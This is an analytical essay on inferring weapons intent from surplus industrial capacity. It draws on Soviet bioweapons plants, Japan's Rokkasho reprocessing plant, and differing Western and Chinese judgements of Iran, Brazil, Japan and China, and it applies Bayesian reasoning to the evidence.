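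The Soviet Union was also a leading producer of single-cell protein, the animal feed in Iraq's cover story for Al Hakam. A feed plant had looked uneconomic in Iraq, but another large fermentation plant in the Soviet Union would have surprised nobody, even if it lost money or stood partly idle. As the 1970 decree shows, officials rather than customers had decided that the industry should expand, and planned economies overbuilt many other civilian industries too.

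Even without a weapons programme, the Soviet Union would probably have had a huge microbiological industry with some idle capacity, so finding spare fermenters would barely have raised the probability that a programme existed.

The equipment and layout were much better evidence. Stepnogorsk had bunkers with concrete walls two metres thick under mounds of earth, and a steel chamber of about 200 cubic metres for testing munitions on animals. It also had a bomb-filling line, which a drug factory would not need, although it might need air filters and sealed doors. Bozheyeva and colleagues could describe these buildings in detail because they visited the site in 1998, after Kazakhstan became independent and took over the plant. In the 1980s a foreign government could have photographed the mounds and the railway from above, but not the machines inside.

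The plant was also badly suited to making medicines. Kazakhstan tried to turn it into a pharmaceutical company, but heating and maintaining the buildings cost so much that its products were overpriced. American specialists who examined the site in 1997 concluded that it would need heavy investment to make pharmaceuticals because the buildings did not meet international quality standards. They thought it could make ethanol or insecticides, which do not require sterile conditions. These findings would have undermined a claim that the Soviet state had built the plant to make medicines, although many ordinary Soviet drug factories might not have met those standards either.

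### What the West suspected and what the defectors added

The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979 increased Western suspicions that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but governments did not respond jointly. By the mid-1980s the United States and Britain had collected a good deal of intelligence pointing to an offensive programme, though not enough to make their leaders confront Moscow.

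Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates his arrival to late October, Zilinskas to March. Pasechnik could identify which supposedly civilian institutes were developing weapons, which satellite pictures and estimates of industrial capacity could not show. In March 1990 the American and British governments formally asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior officials pressed the Soviet leadership. President Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

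Gorbachev allowed a British and American team to visit four Biopreparat research institutes in January 1991, all of which Pasechnik had known well. The months of negotiation beforehand gave the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad the hosts said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors saw enough to confirm Pasechnik's account, but not enough to prove it publicly.

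Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. He had run Stepnogorsk and then become Biopreparat's second-in-command, so he could describe production and the organisation as a whole, whereas Pasechnik had known the research institutes best. Alibek had also taken part in the 1991 visits on the Soviet side, and he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

Relying on defectors is risky, as American analysts learned from the Iraqi defector Curveball. The Soviet defectors' accounts were stronger because two senior people gave them separately and foreign teams then saw some of the sites. Claims about the weapons may still have been exaggerated. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for its intercontinental missiles.

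In September 1992 Russia, which had inherited the programme, signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain. *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported that Russia admitted it had broken the ban on biological weapons until that March and agreed to open its laboratories to inspectors on a reciprocal basis. The three governments also planned a working group to check biological facilities in all three countries for equipment or excess capacity that did not fit their stated purpose. Apart from a few visits, that work never took place.

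American and British teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings, space for filling lines and stronger containment than the current work required. Again, the kind of building was more revealing than its size. Two of the sites, the chemical plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk, shared their grounds with other organisations of concern. Russia insisted on a legal definition of each site, so the visitors could not freely explore the buildings next door. Under the same rule, a team at a place laid out like Stepnogorsk could have spent its two days inspecting Progress without entering the weapons plant.

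### Russian visits to American and British plants

Reciprocal visits had begun before the 1992 statement. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured three American military sites and a private company that made vaccines for the armed forces. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas it saw old fermenters and derelict weapons-filling lines, left over from the programme that ended in 1969. The Soviet side claimed that the United States had a mothballed capability, the same accusation Western governments were making against the Soviet Union.

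In February 1994 a Russian team visited two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, at Vigo in Indiana and Groton in Connecticut, and a government animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York. In March the Russians went to Evans Medical, a Liverpool company they suspected of making anthrax. Evans had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War, but another agency had produced it. The company gave the Russians the access they asked for and could explain its work.

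During the Second World War, the United States installed anthrax fermenters and a weapons-filling line at Vigo. By 1994 they were in ruins, but nobody had paid to remove them. Russian visitors reportedly said that the fermenters were evidence of a secret American programme, and later reported that the facilities could be used for biological weapons. The visit is well established, but the source for their reaction is weak, because Knowledge (XXG)'s *Vigo Ordnance Plant* is a copy of a Wikipedia article.

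Vigo and Stepnogorsk each had idle fermenters that a state had installed to make anthrax, but a government that wants a wartime reserve has to maintain it. In 1991 Stepnogorsk had about 800 employees and some of the most advanced equipment in the Soviet industry, whereas many of the military buildings at Vigo were padlocked and falling apart. The Russian conclusion that Vigo could be used for weapons concerns ability rather than intent, and it would also apply to many other fermentation plants.

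The Russians may have made these accusations mainly to deflect attention from their own programme, though some of them may also have believed them. Zilinskas reports that the security services told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still working on biological weapons. A common version was that it had closed its military laboratories and moved the work into universities and industry, which is close to what the Soviet Union itself had done. Until 1971, American agencies had encouraged the belief in a continuing secret programme by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of one. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that this deception did not influence the decision to break the treaty, and notes that Soviet intelligence never found any such American programme.

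The visits alarmed companies that had no weapons work to hide. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and admitted the Russians only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Pfizer's anger spread to the American drug industry's trade association, and their opposition contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft agreement on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

The talks with Russia also became stuck on procedure. David Franz, an American army scientist who took part in a round in Moscow in October 1994, said in an interview published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that the two sides argued over how many laboratories each could visit and what the hosts could cover up. He recalled that he and a Russian colonel settled the scientific part of the text in about twenty minutes, but the diplomats were still discussing the seating when they returned. The talks ended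 in 1996. Western aid programmes later gave foreigners access to Biopreparat's former sites, where they found ordinary research and commercial work. In 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and that nobody abroad could tell whether they had stopped working on weapons.

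## What innocent reasons do states have for building too much?

Many states with no weapons programme build more than they need. They may want the prestige of a large plant, or subsidies may push an industry past its market. So many people can also come to depend on a project that no official dares to cancel it. These causes leave different evidence from a weapons programme, but finding them doesn't rule one out, because the same motives have helped to produce nuclear weapons.

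### Prestige

A government that builds for prestige chooses a plant's size partly to impress, so the plant can be larger than any demand forecast would justify. Because the government wants an audience, it also leaves a record of speeches, ceremonies and exaggerated announcements. In 2007 Iran put an atom symbol on its 50,000-rial banknote, and its promise two years later to build ten more enrichment plants may have been a similar display. Secret weapons plants get no such publicity; Iraq, for example, did not publicly announce its supposed feed plant at Al Hakam.

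Publicizing a plant is still weak evidence of innocence. In the mid-1960s India's prime minister publicly inaugurated a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and his government presented it as a civilian achievement. India used plutonium from Trombay in the device it exploded in 1974.

Prestige can also lead a state to build the bomb itself. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three models of the decision. In his security model, a state responds to a foreign threat. In his domestic politics model, the bomb serves the interests of nuclear scientists, parts of the armed forces or politicians who need popularity. In his norms model, it is a symbol of what a modern state ought to own, much like a national airline. Sagan used the norms model to explain France's bomb, which Charles de Gaulle associated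 with his country's standing as a great power. He explained India's 1974 test mainly by domestic politics, since the scientists had lobbied for it and Indira Gandhi's government was losing support.

If observers establish that a state would have built its oversized plant for prestige whether or not it wanted weapons, the excess capacity no longer counts as evidence of a weapons programme. The probability of a programme then returns to the base rate, not to zero. It would instead stay above the base rate if states that care this much about nuclear prestige are also more likely than others to want the bomb.

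### Industrial policy

China's steel industry is a well-documented case of subsidised overbuilding. In *Overcapacity in China* (2016), the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China estimated that the country's mills could make 644 million tonnes of crude steel in 2008 but made 512 million. By 2014 capacity had reached 1,140 million tonnes and output 813 million. Unused capacity had grown from 132 million to 327 million tonnes a year, almost twice what the European Union produced.

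After the 2008 financial crisis, Beijing launched a huge construction programme. Provincial officials, whose careers depended partly on local growth, helped mills expand with cheap loans and land. Many provinces planned to supply the same national demand. When growth slowed, local governments kept loss-making mills open to save jobs and tax revenue.

Owners who overbuild like this look for customers. China exported about 112 million tonnes of steel in 2015, and foreign producers complained of dumping. In February 2016 the Chinese government ordered the industry to cut 100 to 150 million tonnes of capacity within five years. A state that overbuilds for weapons has no reason to sell the output at a loss and would resist closing the spare plant. Subsidies also tend to expand a whole industry, whereas a weapons programme needs only a few sites.

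Some spare capacity is normal even without subsidies. According to the Federal Reserve, American manufacturers have used about 78% of their capacity on average since the early 1970s. Companies also misjudge growing markets, as some investors fear they are doing with AI data centres.

Central planning made surplus harder to avoid. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai blamed the "soft budget constraint". The state covered its enterprises' losses, so managers risked very little by asking for factories that proved useless, and every ministry asked for as much investment as it could get. Because supplies were unreliable, enterprises hoarded materials and built their own component workshops, which often stood idle. Planners usually based next year's target on this year's output, so managers had a reason to hide some of their capacity.

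Bad planning of this kind leaves idle machines in many unrelated industries, including those with no military value. But some Soviet surplus was deliberate. In the 1930s, planners expected tractor factories such as the one at Chelyabinsk to be able to make tanks, and Chelyabinsk made them during the Second World War. An observer who blamed all idle Soviet capacity on bad planning would have missed capacity kept for wartime mobilization, including the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk.

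### Bureaucratic momentum at Rokkasho

Since 1993, Japan has been building a plant at Rokkasho, in Aomori prefecture, to reprocess used reactor fuel. The plant will dissolve the fuel and separate out the plutonium and uranium, which manufacturers can combine into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for power reactors. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Japan was then the only state without nuclear weapons pursuing commercial reprocessing.

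Masafumi Takubo, an independent nuclear analyst, and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, are longtime critics of the project. In *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023), they cite the power companies' estimate that the plant would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at its design capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel. Japan's four MOX-ready reactors can together use about 2.1 tonnes a year, according to a 2026 revision of the national reprocessing plan, so Rokkasho at full capacity would produce about three times as much plutonium as Japan can now use. Keeping up would take about thirteen such reactors. In 2020 the power companies set a target of at least twelve by fiscal 2030.

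The comparison changes if the plant is meant to get rid of used fuel. According to AP's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026), the cooling pools at Japan's nuclear power plants held more than 17,000 tons of used fuel in December 2025, nearly 80% of their capacity. Rokkasho would need about 20 years to reprocess that much. Like Iran's enrichment plants, it has too much or too little capacity depending on which need one counts.

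The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, planned to finish the plant in 1997. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counts 27 postponements, the latest to March 2027. A furnace that turns liquid waste into glass had problems in tests that began in 2006, and the regulator created after the 2011 Fukushima accident applied much stricter rules. In July 2026 a senior energy official told Aomori's governor that the plant might be delayed again, Kyodo News (2026) reported. The original construction budget was about 760 billion yen. By 2023 the official estimate for building, running and dismantling the plant was about 14.7 trillion yen, or roughly 100 billion dollars.

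### Why Japan does not stop

Tatsujiro Suzuki, a former vice-chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, describes the pressures to continue reprocessing in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), starting with used fuel that has nowhere else to go. Power companies led the communities around their reactors to expect that the fuel would leave for reprocessing, and the law on final disposal does not allow the companies to bury it untreated. Kansai Electric's June 2026 progress report on moving fuel out of Fukui prefecture, where its reactors are, still assumed that the Rokkasho reprocessing plant would open on schedule.

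Aomori has its own agreement, under which the operator must consider measures if the project runs into "severe difficulties". These include sending the used fuel stored at Rokkasho back to the power plants, which might refuse it. After Fukushima, when the government was considering direct disposal, the village assembly threatened to demand the fuel's removal and to refuse the waste due back from Britain and France. The threat mattered because reactors without storage space have to shut down. But Suzuki reports that the operator's president had suggested the statement behind the scenes, so the plant's owners were partly creating the pressure that they said left them no choice.

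Officials have little to gain from stopping. Suzuki writes that they change posts every two or three years and avoid the risk of reversing an existing policy. Japan cannot recover the money already spent, so it should not affect the decision, but cancellation would force someone to admit the loss and settle the operator's debts. Continuing is easier to finance, because power companies pay a fee on each year's used fuel whether or not the plant runs, and their customers cover it. The energy ministry has also committed itself further. According to minutes of an August 2026 meeting between the ministry and the industry, the companies had sent about 30 extra staff, at the government's request, to help the operator with its safety application.

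The government makes a different case for the plant, which AP summarises as energy for a country with few resources and less, and less toxic, waste. Japan gets the energy only if it burns the plutonium, and Monju, the prototype fast reactor intended for that purpose, failed. On weapons, the government points to a law that limits nuclear energy to peaceful uses, a principle of holding no plutonium without a specific purpose, and IAEA inspections. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026).

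Japan had 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the same report, with 9.9 tonnes in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one weapon, so the total would make about 5,500, which helps to explain why China has often criticised the stock. Japan neither separated nor burned any plutonium that year, but the part held in Japan rose by 15% because 1.3 tonnes came back from France as finished fuel. Counting only the domestic stock would therefore give the false impression that Japan's total had grown.

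Some declared purposes are unconvincing. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026) assigns 3.6 tonnes of plutonium to Joyo, an experimental reactor that would use about 0.1 tonnes a year, so the supply would last about 36 years. Joyo has not run since 2007, and Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* reports that the agency postponed its restart again in April 2026.

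Japan's plutonium stock fell from about 47.3 tonnes at the end of 2017 to 45.7 a year later, which The Japan Times (2019) attributed to greater use in reactors. Under the revised reprocessing plan, the stock is expected to fall to 43.6 tonnes by March 2028, then rise to 45.0 a year later with Rokkasho running. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing the stock in 2018, but Suzuki notes that the policy is not legally binding.

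### What a weapons programme would do differently

Japan's handling of its plutonium would be odd if it were collecting the material for bombs. It has left 78% of the stock in two foreign countries. Only about 67% of the plutonium in Japan consists of fissile isotopes, which readily sustain a chain reaction, because power reactors irradiate fuel for years. Bomb designers prefer plutonium from fuel irradiated for much less time, although American weapons experts say that plutonium from power reactors would also work.

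Rokkasho's pace does not fit an urgent military project either. Iraq built Al Hakam in nine months. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Rokkasho's operator failed to inspect one area for 14 years, and that nearly a tonne of rainwater poured into a building housing an emergency generator. This is strong evidence against a rush to build weapons but weaker evidence against hedging, since a state that only wants the option to build them can wait. A finished Rokkasho would give Japan that option whatever its officials intended.

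Momentum did not lead to large stockpiles everywhere. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland also had fuel reprocessed, but at the end of 2024 each held almost no separated plutonium, according to the Cabinet Office's comparison. Japan's stockpile is unusual for a state without nuclear weapons, though much of the difference comes from the shutdown of its reactors after Fukushima, which left few places to burn MOX. Britain reported 140.9 tonnes of civilian plutonium, and it already has nuclear weapons, so it has no need to hide a bomb programme in its civilian industry.

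### Testing an innocent explanation

Someone determined to excuse a surplus can always find an innocent reason for it. They can attribute a late plant to officials losing control of the project, an early one to the government's wish to impress its neighbours, and an idle one to planners misjudging demand. To avoid this, an observer has to decide beforehand what evidence would count against each explanation.

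| Explanation | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Prestige | The state hides the plant or understates its size |
| Industrial policy | The owner looks for no customers and rejects compensation for closing |
| Central planning | Only industries with military uses have idle plants, and staff keep those plants ready to run |
| Bureaucratic momentum | Work continues at the same pace, or speeds up, after the obstacles to stopping have gone |

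None of these findings would prove a weapons programme, since another innocent explanation might still hold. A government may also conceal the cost of a prestige project, and it may reject compensation because it wants the jobs.

Timing also matters, because an explanation that a state produces only after someone accuses it deserves less weight. Japan's commitments to Aomori go back to the 1980s. Asaishi (2026), who leads a group of plaintiffs suing to stop the project, says that the prefecture wanted to escape depopulation and cover up a failed industrial development, while the power companies wanted somewhere to put their waste. Although he opposes the plant, the motives he gives are all civilian.

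Observers can also suggest another way for the state to meet its stated goal. *Ending Reprocessing in Japan* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2013) proposed keeping used fuel in air-cooled dry casks instead of reprocessing it. Japan has begun to do some of this. Suzuki reports that the town of Genkai has agreed to a dry store at its power plant. In 2023 he wrote that the city of Mutsu in Aomori would accept no fuel for its storage site until Rokkasho was running. The site now takes fuel from two companies, and two more want to use it, according to Jiji Press' *2 Firms Show Interest in Japanese Spent Nuclear Fuel Facility*. If Japan found enough storage, legalised direct disposal and settled with Aomori, but still separated plutonium faster than it could burn it, momentum would be a poor explanation for the surplus.

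This test depends on detailed reporting, but Matsukubo complains in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that, starting with the figures for the end of 2022, the government has reported the holdings of Rokkasho's operator and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency together. The IAEA still receives its own accounts and inspects the sites, so the change mostly affects outside observers. A much more serious sign would be a move to irradiate fuel only briefly before reprocessing it, or to turn plutonium oxide into metal, the usual form in a bomb, because Japan's MOX reactors need neither step.

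## Why is the same surplus read differently in allies and adversaries?

In the 1970s the United States was willing to sell Iran eight power reactors, but in 2005 its vice president cited Iran's interest in nuclear power as a sign that Iran wanted a bomb. Iran had plenty of oil and gas both times. In between, a hostile republic had replaced a friendly monarchy and hidden nuclear work from inspectors, which justified some, but not all, of the change in attitude.

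### The Shah's reactors

Referring to Iran's energy reserves, Vice President Dick Cheney said that "nobody can figure why they need nuclear as well to generate energy". Linzer pointed out in *Past Arguments Don't Square With Current Iran Policy* (2005) that Cheney had held a senior post under President Gerald Ford, whose administration endorsed the Shah's plans for a huge nuclear industry. The Shah said that Iran needed reactors because its oil would eventually run out, and the Islamic Republic later gave the same reason.

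Cheney's argument casts suspicion on ordinary electricity generation and would apply equally to the United Arab Emirates, which has abundant oil and gas and runs four power reactors. Washington supported that project, largely because the Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. At a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026, Shen (2026), in *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, accused "a small number of countries" of double standards and condemned military strikes on nuclear sites under safeguards. He did not name Iran, but the description fits the attacks on its plants. The complaint is stronger for Bushehr, which makes electricity, than for Fordow, which enriched uranium to 60%.

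Some American officials suspected that the Shah might seek nuclear weapons. Declassified records obtained by the National Security Archive (2009) show that in 1974 the Defense Department expected the reactors to enable Iran to produce hundreds of them. That June, when a journalist asked whether Iran would have nuclear weapons, the Shah reportedly answered "without any doubt, and sooner than one would think". His officials denied that he had said it. The American ambassador, Richard Helms, accepted the denial, but CIA analysts wrote later that year that Iran would follow other countries in developing nuclear weapons if it had the facilities and the Shah was still alive in the 1980s. When the Shah told a new ambassador in 1977 that he did not want a reprocessing plant, a Pentagon official drew a small bull next to the words, apparently in disbelief.

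Henry Kissinger, Ford's secretary of state, said in 2005 that the proposed sale of American reactors to Iran had been "a commercial transaction" and that he didn't think proliferation had come up. His own orders from April 1975, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 292*, contradict him. He told American negotiators to insist on approving any reprocessing of American-supplied fuel and to limit the fuel supply to roughly what Iran's American reactors would need. If Iran objected, they could raise the limit to cover all its reactors, but only if the fuel came from an Iranian share in an enrichment plant in the United States. Iran could sell the rest of its share of the fuel to approved countries but could not bring it home. Washington thus compared an ally's supply with its civilian need and arranged to keep any surplus out of the country.

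In the 1970s, Washington objected to Iran, then an ally, having any ability to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium (Byrne and Burr 2015, *Iran's Nuclear Program*). The Shah complained that the French and Germans "would never dream of" making such demands. Washington and Tehran agreed on terms in 1978, but the revolution came before they could sign. By 2015, Byrne and Burr note, Iranian enrichment was an established fact. The United States accepted, within limits, a capability it had refused Iran as an ally, even though Iran was now an enemy. Iran already had its own centrifuges, so Washington had much less say.

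### Brazil's screened centrifuges

Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende is close to Iran's in size relative to need. Meeting its first goal, 70% of the enrichment for the 640-megawatt Angra 1 reactor, takes 54,000 to 63,000 SWU a year, depending on the estimate of need. Iran's installed capacity in early 2025 fell within that range, so a plant of that size could also make enough weapons-grade uranium for about twelve bombs a year.

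In the 1970s and 1980s Brazil's armed forces also ran a secret nuclear programme outside safeguards, and the navy developed the centrifuges that Resende uses. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them, saying it had to protect its technology. Within months Brazil and the agency agreed on a way to inspect the plant without a full view of the machines. Brazil has still not accepted the Additional Protocol, and its navy wants enriched uranium for a submarine.

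Washington stayed calm, and Colin Powell, then secretary of state, said on a visit to Brazil in 2004 that he did not believe the country was seeking nuclear weapons. He had good reasons, because civilian governments had ended the military programme, Brazil had set up a joint inspectorate with Argentina in 1991, and it had declared Resende, whereas Iran built Natanz in secret. Even so, it is hard to imagine the United States accepting screens at Natanz.

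### Plutonium in Japan and China

China accuses Japan, an American ally with no nuclear weapons, of making plutonium for weapons under a civilian label, and the United States makes the same accusation about China's fast reactors.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026), written for that year's treaty conference, says that Japan has long stockpiled plutonium "far beyond civilian needs" and is "only inches away" from the nuclear threshold. Its total of 44.4 tonnes matches Japan's own figures. Its claim that Japan has an operational reprocessing plant is wrong, because Rokkasho is unfinished and the older plant at Tokai has closed. The paper also relies on political remarks. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister would not confirm that a policy review would leave the country's three non-nuclear principles unchanged, and in December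 a senior official in her office said that Japan should have nuclear weapons.

Japan replied on 5 May. In *Statement delivered by H.E. Ambassador KITANO Mitsuru*, Kitano (2026) called Japan a "model state" under safeguards and said its plutonium stock had fallen since 2018. The stock did fall, but only by about 3% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2025. Kitano also said Japan uses most of its plutonium as power plant fuel, although it burned none in 2025. His best point was that an unnamed state had stopped publishing its civilian plutonium holdings in 2017. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, says China has not reported its stock to the IAEA since that year.

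China is building two CFR-600 fast reactors at Xiapu on its south-east coast. A fast reactor can have a blanket of uranium around its core, and neutrons escaping into the blanket turn some of the uranium into plutonium. If the operator removes the blanket early enough, the plutonium is weapons grade. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) stated that the reactors would "reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium" once they were running. It also reported that China was building a third reprocessing plant in Gansu, with a capacity of 200 tonnes of used fuel a year. If the other two are the same size, the three could reprocess 600 tonnes a year, compared with 800 at Japan's Rokkasho plant.

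An earlier edition went further, concluding that China would probably use the reactors and reprocessing plants for its weapons programme despite calling them peaceful, according to The Washington Times (2024). John Plumb, an assistant secretary of defense, told Congress that "breeder reactors are for plutonium, and plutonium is for weapons". A writer in Asia Times objected that the Pentagon "knows better", given the type of plutonium that fast reactors produce. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* answers that debates in the 1980s had already shown how useful such reactors are to a weapons programme, and that Russia's state nuclear company seems aware of the risk from the reactors' blanket.

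Beijing has replied publicly to the Pentagon's reports in general terms. Reuters' *China says US Pentagon report on nuclear warheads distorts facts* (2023) quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who called that year's report "full of prejudice" without elaborating. After a draft of the 2025 report leaked, another spokesperson told the United States to reduce its own arsenal first, according to Reuters' *China implies US hypocrisy over nuclear disarmament* (2025). Neither reply explains how the reactors fit China's civilian needs.

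Plumb's reasoning would also cast suspicion on Japan, which built a fast reactor at Monju. The suspicion of China is stronger because of its demand for weapons plutonium. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that China cannot currently make plutonium in large quantities and would probably need more to keep expanding its arsenal. The Pentagon expects that arsenal to grow from a little over 600 warheads in 2024 to more than 1,000 by 2030. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor puts China's military plutonium at 2.9 tonnes, enough for about 725 warheads at 4 kilograms each. The two reactors would help fill that gap, but they could also supply a civilian programme.

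China's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also differs from Japan's. The treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state and does not forbid it to make more plutonium for bombs. The Pentagon knows China has a weapons programme and is asking whether these reactors are part of it, while China is asking whether Japan has a weapons programme at all.

### Track records and inspections

Governments can have good reasons to suspect one country more than another before they consider its surplus. Iran had failed to report several nuclear sites and purchases of nuclear material. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, as saying that Iran had "clearly cheated in the past", though he added that inspectors had seen no evidence that it was still cheating. Governments that knew about this record were right to suspect Iran more than Japan, where inspectors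 have wide access and the IAEA has found nothing missing.

Iran's record doesn't fully explain the difference, though. In the 1980s and 1990s the United States pressed other countries not to supply Iran's reactor programme, years before the world learned of Natanz in 2002. The United States had other grounds for hostility, including the seizure of its embassy staff in 1979, but these had little bearing on whether Iran needed electricity.

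An alliance is also a weaker reassurance than it seems. American protection reduces an ally's need for its own bomb, but South Korea had a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s despite having American troops on its soil. The National Security Archive has published American intelligence on the programme from 1975. Threats increase the need for a bomb. Japan is close to North Korea and to China, whose growing arsenal is one of the better reasons for Japan to want one. An analyst who considers motives should therefore assign Japan a somewhat higher probability of weapons intent than its inspection record suggests, partly because of China's own conduct.

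### Friends and enemies

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that friendship changes how threatening a capability looks. In his example, 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not. Friendship and enmity, in his view, depend on what the two sides have come to understand about each other.

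Wendt's example concerns known weapons, so it explains fear better than judgements of intent. Washington could think a friend and an enemy equally likely to want a bomb and still worry more about the enemy. The Ford administration's papers fit that pattern fairly well, since officials thought the Shah might want weapons and still offered him reactors. Wendt also thought that states learn enmity from each other's behaviour. If so, identity and track record overlap, and an observer can separate them only when one changes without the other. Iran came close to this in 1979, when its relationship with the United States collapsed but its nuclear equipment stayed the same, and American policy changed at once.

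In a 2013 article that preceded her book *Knowing the Adversary*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 documents to examine how British officials judged Nazi Germany's intentions and how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union's. She found that intelligence services concentrated on military inventories, which they had the staff and expertise to count. Political leaders gave more weight to their existing beliefs and to vivid impressions, for example from personal meetings with the other side's leaders. Officials who already distrusted an adversary tended to dismiss even major concessions as a trick or a response to economic trouble.

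On this account, intelligence analysts would notice surplus capacity, but their leaders might not. The American records from 1974 offer a small example. Helms took the Shah's assurances at face value, while the CIA's analysts asked what Iran could do once it had the facilities, although they also considered the Shah's ambition. China's working paper leans towards vivid evidence, giving more space to what Japanese politicians said than to how Japan would use its plutonium. But Yarhi-Milo's cases all concern adversaries, and none centred on a nuclear programme. She also did not try to establish whether the officials were right.

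### Accusations with a political use

Governments may also apply the argument only where it suits them. Xinhua's *Beijing* (2026) reported that on 8 January a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, discussing a research report released that morning, called the "nuclear ambitions" of Japan's right wing a serious threat to world peace. Japan protested that same week against a Chinese ban on exporting dual-use goods to it, according to Asia News Network's *China accuses Japan of rising nuclear ambitions under its right-leaning government*. The timing suggests that China was putting pressure on Japan, but the research report came three weeks after a Japanese official had called for nuclear weapons, so China could also have been genuinely alarmed. Better evidence of selective use is that China stopped publishing figures for its own civilian stock while demanding that Japan balance supply and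 demand.

Political interest explains the Ford administration's behaviour less well. The United States was entering a recession, wanted to sell reactors, and relied on the Shah to protect its interests in the Gulf. If politics had decided everything, Washington would have dropped its veto over reprocessing, especially as France and West Germany were competing for the business, but the talks dragged on for years. Kissinger's 2005 account made the United States look more trusting of its former ally than it had been, and anyone who believed him would overestimate the double standard.

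### What the surplus adds to distrust

Suppose a government estimates a 2% chance that an ally has a weapons programme and a 30% chance that a rival does. The table shows how much the same surplus should raise each estimate. It uses the likelihood ratios from the earlier worked example for cases where innocent states rarely overbuild, where observers are unsure of civilian need, and where most innocent states overbuild.

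| Strength of the evidence | Likelihood ratio | Ally, starting at 2% | Rival, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent surplus is rare | 8 | 14% | 77% |
| Need is uncertain | 2.2 | 4% | 49% |
| Innocent surplus is common | 1.3 | 3% | 36% |

In the last row, the rival is still about fourteen times as likely as the ally to have a programme, but almost all of that difference existed before anyone measured a plant. A government that accuses the rival on this evidence is relying mostly on the distrust it already had.

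Analysts can legitimately start from different probabilities of weapons intent for different countries, but using a different likelihood ratio for each country without evidence is a mistake. If they assume that an ally overbuilt through bad planning but that a rival would never do so, they will put the probability at 3% for the ally and 77% for the rival, when using the same ratio for both would put the rival at 36%. Cheney's remark has this flaw. Iran's hidden sites were a reason to start from a higher probability, but they did not make nuclear power a stranger choice for a country with oil.

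Giving the same surplus different weight as evidence can be fair if the facts support it. Observers know a great deal about why Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is late and why Japan can't cancel it, but much less about decisions in Beijing or Tehran. A secretive state will therefore look worse, which is partly its own fault.

### An even test

An inspectorate can avoid most of this problem by leaving the starting probability of weapons intent to governments and reporting only on the plant. It would use one published method to estimate civilian need, as a range, for every state with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Any state whose surplus exceeded a common threshold would have to provide the same documents and access.

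If applied only to size, this test would flag Japan, because of its Rokkasho plant, before Iran. Iran would pass because its centrifuges in early 2025 could not have fuelled Bushehr, and Brazil's plant at Resende would pass too. But Iran would fail a separate check on the kind of material, because it had no reactor that could use uranium enriched to 60%. Japan could answer questions about Rokkasho with its inspection record and its dated agreements with Aomori, while Iran would have much less to offer.

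A Chinese working paper asks the IAEA to look beyond plants and material, take full account of "the words and actions of the States", and inspect Japan more often. Statements can be evidence of intent, because an official who calls for nuclear weapons is more believable than one who denies wanting them. But the agency would have to weigh every politician's speech in every country, and governments would disagree about which speeches counted. Inspecting Japan more often would also single out one state by name, which an even-handed test is meant to prevent. Removing the names from the data would not help much, since so few countries have these plants that any specialist would recognise them.

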